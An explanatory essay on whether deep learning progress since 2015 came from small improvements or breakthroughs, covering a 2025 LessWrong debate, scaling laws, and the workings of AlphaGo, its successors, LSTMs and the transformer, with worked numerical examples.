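# Small improvements or breakthroughs? How deep learning has progressed since 2015, from AlphaGo to the transformer and after

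## What counts as a small improvement and what counts as a breakthrough

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a neural network, a program with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, learns a task from examples or practice. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion of the board game Go. It combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. A year later researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design in which each position in a text can draw directly on others. It soon replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one step at a time. Nearly all of today's large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, are based on the transformer. Developers now train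 them further on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the resulting systems write software and prove theorems.

People who know this history well disagree about whether the gains came from many small and medium improvements or from a few large breakthroughs. The answer affects what to expect next, because progress that comes mostly from small steps should continue for as long as people keep finding and funding them, while progress that depends on a few large ideas could stall for years and then move quickly. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "continuous" and "breakthrough" to mean different things.

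### A dispute from 2025

On 5 March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, published *A Bear Case*, a sceptical post about language models. Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving them would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can), and that someone would eventually find a different approach that would. Language models have since done much better at mathematics and programming than Ruthenis expected. The argument in the comments about how technologies change does not depend on those forecasts.

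One reader objected that gradual improvement can achieve a lot. Human intelligence evolved through many small changes, and nobody can easily name the one algorithm that made modern language models work. Ruthenis replied that small changes add up to something new only in a particular kind of search. Evolution can turn one organism into another through small edits to the genome because the organisms in between are viable. Training a neural network is similar, since each small adjustment of its numbers tends to reduce its error. Inventors have no such path, Ruthenis argued, and nobody arrived at the airplane by improving carriages or at the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT.

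A second reader thought this asked for too much, because progress can be gradual without a smooth path between every pair of possible designs, as long as there are many separate places to improve and each yields a little. The reader's example was the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the record times, all on the same set of eight graphics processors. The time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025 and, after a lull, to 2 minutes and 20 seconds later that year. The reader counted 21 distinct innovations behind the drop from 45 minutes to 3, touching almost every part of the model and its training code.

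Ruthenis had described the step from simple, fully connected networks to transformers as an obvious leap. Other readers found the comparison odd because several kinds of network came between the two. The transformer's immediate predecessor was the LSTM, and even that step was gradual, since attention, the mechanism at the transformer's centre, was already about three years old and had greatly improved machine translation. One of these readers concluded that the past decade's progress came mostly from many fairly small improvements, along with gradual shifts in the leading approach. This reader considered machine translation the last clear case of one approach replacing another, as neural networks began to replace complicated hand-designed systems in 2014.

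Ruthenis replied that the same reasoning would "prove" that people invented the car by tinkering with carriages and breeding horses. Today's best technology can usually be traced back through a series of modest improvements, but the earlier technologies in that series may not have been the best at the job in their own time. The car, for example, developed partly from engines and bicycles, and for most of the time that inventors were improving those, the best way to get about was a horse.

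I think is a trap for anyone who writes the history of a successful method.

In hindsight, the development of almost any series of related methods looks gradual, because the history leaves out the rival methods that led the field at the time. Correcting for this requires dated records of the best methods in each year, as well as an account of how each method developed from earlier ones.

Late in the exchange, Ruthenis noticed that the two sides had ended up discussing different things. The readers were mostly defending the view that performance improves gradually, while Ruthenis had been arguing against the view that design changes gradually.

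### Design, performance and rate

The dispute runs together three questions, and a technology can get a different answer on each:

- **Design:** does the new method descend from the method it replaces, or from somewhere else?
- **Performance:** do measured results move along the earlier trend, or jump above it?
- **Rate:** do results improve faster per year after the change than before it?

The car was a completely new design, with no parts that came from a horse, but one reader in the thread judged that a car of about 1910 was only a little better than a horse. The same reader guessed that cars less than doubled the rate at which long-distance travel in the United States was speeding up, because better roads, ships and railways were already speeding it up. Refrigeration looked similar, since early machines could contaminate the ice with ammonia and had to compete with natural ice shipped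 from Maine. Of the examples in the thread, the reader accepted only rockets as a real jump in performance. These are offhand estimates with no data behind them, but they are enough to show that a completely new design does not have to bring a jump in performance.

Ruthenis suggested a reason why a new approach can overtake an old one without a jump in performance. It tends to start out promising in theory but bad in practice. Its supporters tinker with prototypes, and customers switch once it is slightly better than the old one. Suppose the new technology starts out worse but improves faster. The record tracks whichever technology is better at the time, so it gets steeper when the new one overtakes the old but does not jump. It jumps only if the new method goes from worse than the old one to much better between two entries in the record. That can happen if its developers work out of public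 view, or if somebody suddenly spends far more on it than anyone had before.

A company could also leap above the trend without a new idea, by running an existing design on a hundred times more hardware. And a minor change in design could have large effects elsewhere. *A Bear Case*, for example, allowed that the missing approach might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" (LLM stands for large language model).

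An *incremental improvement* keeps the existing method and makes it somewhat better. A *paradigm shift* replaces the leading method with one that has a different central idea. Both terms refer to a method's design unless otherwise specified, but people can apply them differently to the same facts. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, points out that the source code of a modern open language model still looks much like the 2017 transformer, a stack of the same three kinds of component, although almost every detail has changed. Someone looking at the overall structure might therefore see one invention refined over nine years, while someone looking at the details might see many inventions.

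The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm". In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he contrasted normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept, with revolutions, in which they replace that framework after running into problems they cannot solve within it. Part of this applies to deep learning, where researchers do gather around a shared model and spend most of their time refining it.

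The rest of Kuhn's account fits an engineering field badly. Kuhn thought that scientists on either side of a revolution partly lack a common standard for comparing their theories, but engineers can run an LSTM and a transformer on the same text and see which predicts it better. Engineers may also abandon a method that hasn't failed. LSTMs were still improving when transformers overtook them. And engineers freely carry parts of the old method into the new one, as they did with attention, so a new design may only partly replace the old one.

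### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Answering questions about performance and rate requires measurements such as *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a transformer, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

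*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p over a text the model did not train on, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The target in the NanoGPT speedrun is a loss of 3.28, which corresponds to a *perplexity* of e^3.28, or about 27. A model at that level is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 27 possible tokens.

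Loss is a convenient measure because it changes smoothly, but it is only a proxy for what people can do with a model. *A Bear Case* accepted that loss would keep falling as models grew but denied that this amounted to general intelligence or usefulness. A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in performance on a practical task, so a smooth loss curve does not guarantee smooth progress in practical use.

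A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates loss to compute, model size or the amount of data. Usually it is a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, E is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion, about 11% if α is 0.05. Steady gains therefore take exponentially growing compute. Scaling laws are not unique to transformers. Researchers at Baidu published power laws for LSTM language models in December 2017, half a year after the transformer paper.

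Better algorithms shift the curve, and the *compute-equivalent gain* expresses the shift as a multiplier. It is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to rise to match the new method. A gain of 2 means equal quality for half the compute. In symbols, the gain G at compute C satisfies

L_old(G × C) = L_new(C)

When α is small, a slight drop in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. With α at 0.05, a method that cuts the loss above the floor by 1% has a gain of about 1.22, meaning the old method would need about 22% more compute to match it.

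If the two curves have the same floor and the same α, G is the same at every scale, so one number describes the improvement completely. If the new method has a larger α, its curve falls faster and G grows with compute. With an α 1.2 times that of the old method, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies G by about 1.6. Such a change is a *scale-dependent improvement*, and a single multiplier for it can be badly misleading unless the amount of compute is also given. The transformer seems to be an example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on LessWrong, describes its advantage over the LSTM as growing with scale.

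The speedrun records are close to compute-equivalent gains but not identical to them, because they measure time. Faster code and number formats that the processors handle more quickly can improve a record without reducing the number of operations.

### Playing strength and jumps

Games have their own yardstick. An *Elo rating* is a number for a player's strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

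1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player with a 230-point rating lead is expected to score about 79% of the available game points, and one with a 460-point lead about 93%. Each additional 230 rating points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about 3.8, wherever the two players are on the scale. Ratings are relative to a pool of opponents, so a rating from one pool can't safely be applied to another.

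*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the most useful definition for jumps in performance. It defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would predict, and gives its size in years of progress at the old rate. If the best program in some game has been gaining 50 Elo points a year and a new one comes out 250 points above the trend, that is a discontinuity of five years. The group's own example is computer chess, where it found a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare across technology in general. The group had not finished its search, but it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases.

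The unit makes fields as different as chess and bridge-building comparable, but AI Impacts acknowledges that using it takes a good deal of judgment. Someone has to decide how to extend the old trend. The same 250 points would count as ten years of progress in a game where programs had been gaining only 25 points a year, so a large discontinuity is easier to achieve in a slow-moving field. The choice of measure matters too. AI Impacts excludes cases where a measure rises from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of any brand would count as infinite progress in the number of those scooters. It raises a related doubt about AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned several games with one system. AlphaZero may have been a leap in the ability to play many games with a single program, but it is unclear whether anyone had been trying hard to improve on that measure before.

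A change in the rate of progress is harder to establish than a jump. One result can show a jump if the earlier trend is clear, but showing a change in rate takes several years of results before and after it.

### Dividing the credit

To judge whether small or large improvements mattered more, we need a way to divide the total gain between them. Compute-equivalent gains multiply if they do not interfere with each other, so a twofold gain followed by a threefold gain makes a sixfold gain. If a field became 100 times more efficient through one tenfold step and ten 1.26-fold steps, the ten small steps together contributed a factor of ten, the same as the large step.

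Subtraction gives nonsense here. If the large step came first, it took efficiency from 1 to 10, which is 9 of the 99 units gained, or 9%. If it came last, it took efficiency from 10 to 100 and gets 91%. Logarithms remove the dependence on order, because they turn multiplication into addition. The share of a step with gain g in a total gain G is

log g / log G

The tenfold step gets log 10 / log 100, which is one half, and the ten small steps share the other half.

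In the speedrun, the fall from 3 minutes to 2 minutes and 20 seconds was less than 2% of all the time contestants had saved since the 45-minute start, but about 8% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If the earlier fifteenfold gain were spread evenly over its 21 innovations, each would have increased speed by about 14%.

Log shares also have weaknesses. When changes work only in combination, the credit each one gets depends on which is added first. A bigger problem is that the value of some improvements depends on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, besides the transformer, at perhaps tenfold, leaving aside several categories that it treats separately. The transformer would then account for half of the combined log gain at a scale where it is worth a factor of ten over the LSTM, but two thirds at a scale where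 it is worth a factor of 100, even though the history is the same.

The number of breakthroughs we count also depends on what we treat as a single step. Ten changes that each improve results by a factor of 1.26 together give about a tenfold gain, which looks like a breakthrough if they appear in one paper but like steady progress if they are spread over ten. The transformer paper and AlphaGo each combined several ideas, so we need to identify which of those ideas were new.

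## How AlphaGo worked and which of its parts were new

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Chess programs had long looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula written by experts, but this approach failed in Go. A position often offers a hundred or more legal moves, and a single stone can decide whether a large group of others survives or is captured. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb that worked well enough in Go, so knowledge of the game had to come from machine learning.

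AlphaGo took a search method that Go programs had used since 2006 and added neural networks to supply the missing judgement.

### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* chooses a move by growing a tree of possible continuations, guided by statistics from earlier visits. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 and used it in his Go program Crazy Stone. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe the standard version, which repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

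1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score under a formula given below.
2. *Expansion.* When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates who is winning there. The simplest way is a *rollout*, in which the program plays random moves until the game ends and notes the winner.
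4. *Backup.* It adds the result to the statistics of every move on the path it took.

The program then plays the move it has tried most often. A single random game is a poor guide to who is winning, but the averages become more reliable as results accumulate, and the search mostly explores moves that keep doing well.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the usual selection formula in 2006. It gives each move the score

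r/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where r is the total reward from simulations that went through the move, n is the number of those simulations, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the search has neglected. For an untried move the second term is infinite, so the search has to try every legal move once before it can concentrate on the good ones. In Go that wastes many simulations on moves no experienced player would consider.

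### How the networks guide the search

AlphaGo used a *policy network*, which gives each possible move in a position a probability, and a *value network*, which estimates who will win from that position. The policy network makes the search tree narrower, and the value network makes it shallower because the program can judge a position without playing on to the end.

The selection formula changes to include the policy network's probabilities. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the version from one of AlphaGo's successors, which builds on a rule that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. Slightly simplified, the score of a move is

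Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations through this move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from the position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows to about 1.9 after 20,000 visits.

Suppose a position has two moves. The search has tried move A 12 times with an average result of 0.6, and move B 4 times with an average of 0.5. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. N is 16, so √N is 4, and the scores are

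A: 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.83

B: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.90

The search picks B because it has tried B much less, even though A has the higher average so far. If this simulation returns only 0.2, B's average drops to 0.44. The scores become 0.84 for A and 0.78 for B, so the next simulation goes back to A.

If the policy network had given B a probability of only 0.1 and A 0.9, B would have scored 0.60 against 0.95 for A, and the search would have waited longer before trying B. Using the network's probabilities in this way saves effort, but it can also make the search miss a good move that the network underrates. AlphaGo Zero, the next major version, adds some random noise to the probabilities at the current position so that the search may try any move there.

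### How DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo

DeepMind presented AlphaGo in *Nature* in January 2016, in the paper *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. A reader's summary of the paper describes three stages of training. First, a policy network learned to predict human experts' moves from about 30 million positions. A copy then played against itself and improved through REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Finally, the value network learned to predict the winners of games this second network played against itself.

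The value network depended on the earlier stages. Positions from the same game are so alike that a network trained on them can memorize the result instead of learning to judge the board, so DeepMind took only one position from each game. This required a huge number of games, which only a quick player could produce, and a policy network is quick when it plays without search.

During play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a small, fast predictor chose the moves. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) reports that this predictor took two microseconds per move and matched the human choice 24% of the time. DeepMind guided the tree search with the network that had learned from humans because it worked better for this purpose than the stronger self-play version. Self-play therefore contributed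 mainly through the value network.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy and forecasting, stressed that DeepMind had trained the system in stages rather than end to end, as a single network that learns the whole task at once, and that the tree search used some hand-made features. Many reports of the victory missed both facts. The choice of stages also drew on team members' expertise in computer Go.

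### Where the parts came from

Self-play is the oldest technique in AlphaGo. Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM learned partly from games against itself in the 1950s. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, which came close to the best human backgammon players. Its neural network, which would now be called a value network, learned to judge positions from self-play. It used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one. Researchers tried similar methods in Go from 1994, and later in chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but none produced a Go program that could challenge professionals.

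Useful networks for predicting moves came much later. They are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image and had transformed image recognition in 2012. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that these networks suit Go well because its rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are adjacent. According to a University of Alberta course timeline, DeepMind's first network for predicting expert moves dates from December 2014, and one that a group in Edinburgh built independently dates from February 2015.

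DeepMind's network predicted the human move 55% of the time. The same team had already connected it to a tree search, and Tian and Zhu report that the combined player won 87% of its games against the network alone. DeepMind was therefore using a policy network to guide Monte Carlo tree search before AlphaGo.

Tian, at Facebook, and Zhu, at Rutgers University, were working on the same combination. Their program, darkforest, first played the public on an online Go server on 31 August 2015, before AlphaGo's secret match against the European champion Fan Hui that October. Its network learned to predict the next few moves instead of one. With tree search, it reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, and matched the best programs other than AlphaGo. It came third in a computer tournament in January 2016. Darkforest had no value network and judged positions by rollouts. Brundage estimated that the Facebook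 team had one or two people and DeepMind's had 15 to 20, and noted that the leading program Zen had reportedly begun to use neural networks too.

According to Brundage, the *Nature* paper claimed as its contributions the policy and value networks and the way it integrated them with tree search. The claim is weakest for the policy network, given the work of 2014 and 2015, and stronger for the value network. Judging positions with a neural network was an old idea, but nobody had done it well enough in Go to help a strong program, and DeepMind had to work out how to generate the training games. In *From games to biology and beyond*, a retrospective written ten years later, DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2026) says the company pioneered the combination of deep networks, search and reinforcement learning. That seems fair for the combination, though not for each of its parts.

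### The loop in which search teaches the network

In the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the networks guided the search but were not trained on its results. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, also used the search results for training.

AlphaGo Zero starts with a network whose numbers are random. The program plays games against itself and runs a tree search before every move. For each position it stores π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and z, the final result of the game. It then trains the network to predict both and uses the improved network in the next games. Silver and colleagues give the quantity that training reduces, here for AlphaZero, the version that followed:

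(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a) + a penalty on large parameters

In this formula z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's prediction of z, and p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who wins, and the second shrinks as its probabilities get closer to the search's choices.

Suppose the network gives moves A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but in 800 simulations the search visits A 200 times and B 600 times. The targets are then 0.25 and 0.75, and the second term is 0.81. If the network's probabilities are changed to match the targets, the term drops to its minimum of 0.56. Next time, the network will give B the higher probability before any search, and the search can use its simulations to explore what happens after B.

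The loop works because a search that looks ahead usually plays better than the network that guides it. By imitating the search, the network learns to produce in one quick evaluation some of what the search took hundreds of simulations to find. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. Training on real game results keeps the value estimates tied to who wins under the rules. Anthony and colleagues point out that the speed of learning is limited by how much better the search is than the network and how closely the network can imitate it. If the search stops improving on the network's moves, the network has nothing more to learn from it.

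Anthony, Tian and Barber, mostly based at University College London, had independently developed the same loop under the name *Expert Iteration*. They published their first version after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it appeared. They tested the method on a small 9 by 9 board in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

They began with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and trained a network to imitate it. Imitation alone produced a network about as strong as the search, which won 87 of 162 games against it. When this network guided the search, the combination beat the ordinary search in 97% of games. They then repeated the cycle, training networks to imitate the guided search, and later networks comfortably beat searches from earlier in training. This method also learned faster and more steadily than REINFORCE, the self-play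 method in the first AlphaGo, when both started from the same network.

When both programs used 10,000 simulations per move, the final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, an older version of the champion Hex program that relied on a hand-made theorem prover. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their program.

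### What each successor removed

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and its input described the board using only the basic rules. It dropped rollouts and merged the policy and value networks into one. It added the residual network, a design for very deep networks borrowed from 2015 work on image recognition.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in December 2017, changed little in AlphaGo Zero's algorithm. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference to play. This is not true of chess, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero also predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. It updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a new one won 55% of the games between them. DeepMind used almost all the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, but trained a separate copy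 of AlphaZero for each game.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, removed the game's rules from the search. AlphaZero had used them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognize the end of a game. MuZero instead turns the current position into a set of numbers, called a hidden state, and learns a function that predicts the next hidden state from the current one and a possible move. These numbers don't have to describe a real board, as long as the network can use them to predict policies, values and rewards correctly. The program still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it predicts during the search.

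| System | Source of training data | What the new design removed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, then self-play | (first version) |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play | Human games, hand-made features, rollouts |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Self-play | Use of Go's symmetries, tuning for each game |
| MuZero (2019) | Self-play, or play in video games | The rules of the game inside the search |

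MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. DeepMind had designed AlphaZero for two-player games in which only the final result counts, whereas an Atari game has a single player who scores points along the way. MuZero kept much of AlphaZero's network design and, for board games, the same search constants and 800 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues name value prediction networks, from 2017, as perhaps the closest predecessor to MuZero's learned model. Those networks also searched with a learned model but had no policy network.

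### Old parts or a new loop?

The first AlphaGo can be seen as a recombination of known parts. Nearly every part had a published precedent, and a much smaller team at Facebook combined most of the same parts at about the same time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very abruptly, accepts this account of the design but does not think it implies gradual progress. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he notes that AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength even though very little in it was new, if one counts parts like matrix multiplication and standard network components. He argues that an earlier system with "19 out of 20 critical insights" need not have 95% of the later system's ability.

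The arithmetic supports him. If each of 20 insights multiplies some measure of ability by 1.26, a system with 19 of them has 79% of the full ability. If the missing insight multiplies ability by ten, the system has 10%, and if the system cannot work without that insight, it has none. So we can't determine how close two systems are in performance by counting the parts they share.

Go provides some evidence for this. Tian and Zhu's best network without search won 73% of its games against the program Pachi at a demanding setting, where DeepMind's network from 2014 had won 11%. Yet the networks in their experiments predicted human moves only about two percentage points more accurately than DeepMind's. In many games a few moves decide the result, so average accuracy is a poor guide to playing strength.

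Still, Go programs that lacked AlphaGo's last few parts played well. Programs using ordinary tree search already played like good amateurs, and darkforest, which had most of the parts, was among the best programs in the world. So Go is evidence that a missing part can matter a great deal, but not that a system with 19 of 20 insights will achieve almost nothing.

A history based on published systems misses what happened inside DeepMind. One question raised on Issawiki is how many designs the company tried before AlphaGo, and how good the second-best was. The answer could make AlphaGo's development look much more gradual than it did from outside.

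The change from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero happened in stages, and DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero describes two versions in between. For the version that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained the value network on games that AlphaGo had played using search, and repeated this step several times, which was a partial form of the loop. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals online around New Year 2017, used the full loop but still started from human games and kept the hand-made features.

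The argument for a real invention is that none of the parts from 2015 contained the completed loop. A network trained to predict human moves can't identify the bad ones. Ordinary tree search can, but its results don't improve later searches. The loop uses those results as training data, so the program can keep improving without a stronger teacher.

The loop had some precedents. Samuel's checkers program already adjusted its judgement of a position to agree with what it found by looking ahead, and in 2009 a group that included David Silver, later AlphaGo's lead researcher, did something similar in chess. In 2014 another group trained a network to imitate tree search on Atari games, but the network played much worse than the search, and they did not use it to improve the search. The new element in 2017 was a deep network that learned its moves from the search and also guided it, starting from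 random play. Two teams developed this independently within months of each other, which suggests that the step was within reach once the parts existed, though it may still have been a large one.

I would therefore call the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui mostly a recombination of existing methods, with the value network as its most original part. AlphaGo Zero is closer to a paradigm shift in design, since it learned from its own search instead of from people. But it came more than a year after the victory over Lee Sedol, so it cannot explain that victory.

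Whether AlphaZero was a small improvement or a breakthrough also depends on the field. Within DeepMind's own series it was a small improvement, since it made AlphaGo Zero more general with few changes. In chess, its design was completely different from that of the leading programs, which combined hand-made scoring formulas with a search that covered enormous numbers of positions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the leading program, Stockfish, and it lost none of the 100 games in Silver and colleagues' match. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions but kept their own search method.

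## How the transformer replaced the LSTM and what has changed in it since

Researchers at Google designed the transformer for machine translation. Many of the best translation systems at the time were LSTMs with attention added, and nearly every part of the transformer was already in use in those systems or in image recognition. The designers' boldest choice was to drop the recurrent network and keep attention, which most others had treated as an addition to it.

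### How an LSTM carries information

A *recurrent network* reads a text one token at a time. After each token it updates its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that has to hold everything it will need later. A simple recurrent network overwrites the whole list at every step, so traces of early words fade quickly. Training is difficult for a similar reason. For the network to learn that an early word mattered, a correction signal called the gradient has to pass back through every later step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, about 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 steps.

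Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997 to solve this problem. It has a second list of numbers, the *cell*, which changes mainly by addition. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, give the update in a compact form:

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × ĉ_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The cell is c, the hidden state is h, and ĉ is new content from the current token. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The factors f, i and o are the forget, input and output *gates*. Each is between 0 and 1, and the network computes them from the current token and the previous hidden state.

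An LSTM might store the value 0.8 in its cell to mark the subject of a sentence as plural. While reading a long clause before the verb, it can hold the forget gate at 0.99 and the input gate near 0, so that 37% of the value remains after 100 tokens. The gradient also survives because the forget gate stays close to 1. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a well-trained LSTM can preserve information over several hundred steps.

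The LSTM had also developed through small changes, such as the addition of a forget gate, which the first version lacked. By 2015, further changes of this kind seemed to bring little improvement. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, tuning each variant separately over 5,400 training runs. None was significantly better than the standard design, and removing the forget gate was among the changes that hurt performance most.

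The LSTM still had two weaknesses. Its cell has a fixed size, so a long text has to fit into the same few hundred or few thousand numbers as a short one. And because the gates depend on the previous hidden state, the network can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, and a long chain of dependent steps leaves much of that capacity idle.

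### Attention began as an addition

The first neural translation systems used two recurrent networks. An *encoder* compressed the source sentence into one list of numbers, and a *decoder* wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single list was a bottleneck, so their encoder kept a separate list for every source word. Before writing each word, the decoder scored all the source words for relevance, turned the scores into weights that sum to 1, and used the weighted average of the lists.

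They trained both designs on the same English–French data and measured them in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with human ones. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.3, but the attention model did slightly better than Moses on sentences without rare words. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5.0 points from attention between English and German. Both gains are larger than any the transformer later made over the best earlier systems, though it is easier to improve on a weak baseline.

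*Self-attention* lets each word in a text draw on other words in the same text. Cheng and colleagues built it into an LSTM in 2016, and perplexity on a small standard collection of English text fell from 115 to 108. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model made little use of word order. One of its designers, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in the project that produced the transformer.

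Several other parts came from outside translation:

- *Residual connections* add a layer's input to its output, so that the layer only has to learn a correction. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, used them to train networks up to 152 layers deep.
- *Layer normalization* rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard range. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, developed it partly because an earlier technique was hard to apply to recurrent networks.
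- Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, is an *optimizer*, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters. It adapts the size of the adjustment to each parameter's recent gradients.

Even the aim of training on all positions at once predated the transformer. The translation systems ByteNet (2016) and ConvS2S (2017) trained this way using convolutional networks, but the farther apart two words were, the more operations these systems needed to relate them.

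### How the transformer computes attention

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three new lists, the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens and returns a blend of their values, with more weight on the values whose keys match the query well. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this for all tokens together as

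Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. *Softmax* turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

This example computes the output for "slept" in the text "the cat slept", using made-up numbers. The query for "slept" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Keys have four entries, so √d is 2.

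| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| slept | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |

The product in the third column multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The output is the weighted sum of the values, (2.75, 0.58), which comes mostly from "cat". The model has passed information about the subject to the verb in a single step, and would still need only one step if 500 words separated them.

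Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. If each key and query has 64 entries of typical size 1, their dot product is typically about 8 in size. A gap of 8 between two scores would give one word almost 3,000 times the weight of the other, and softmax has tiny gradients in that range. Dividing by √64, or 8, reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues call them *heads*, and their smaller model has eight per layer. A single head would average together everything a token draws from the others. After attention, a *feed-forward network* processes each position separately. The attention formula ignores word order, so the designers added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token based on its position.

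### Training on all positions at once

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a transformer can predict every next token at the same time, provided that no position can use the tokens it has to predict. A mask ensures this by setting the attention scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero. Most of the remaining work is large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very efficiently. The trained model can also read all the tokens in a prompt at once, but it still writes one token at a time.

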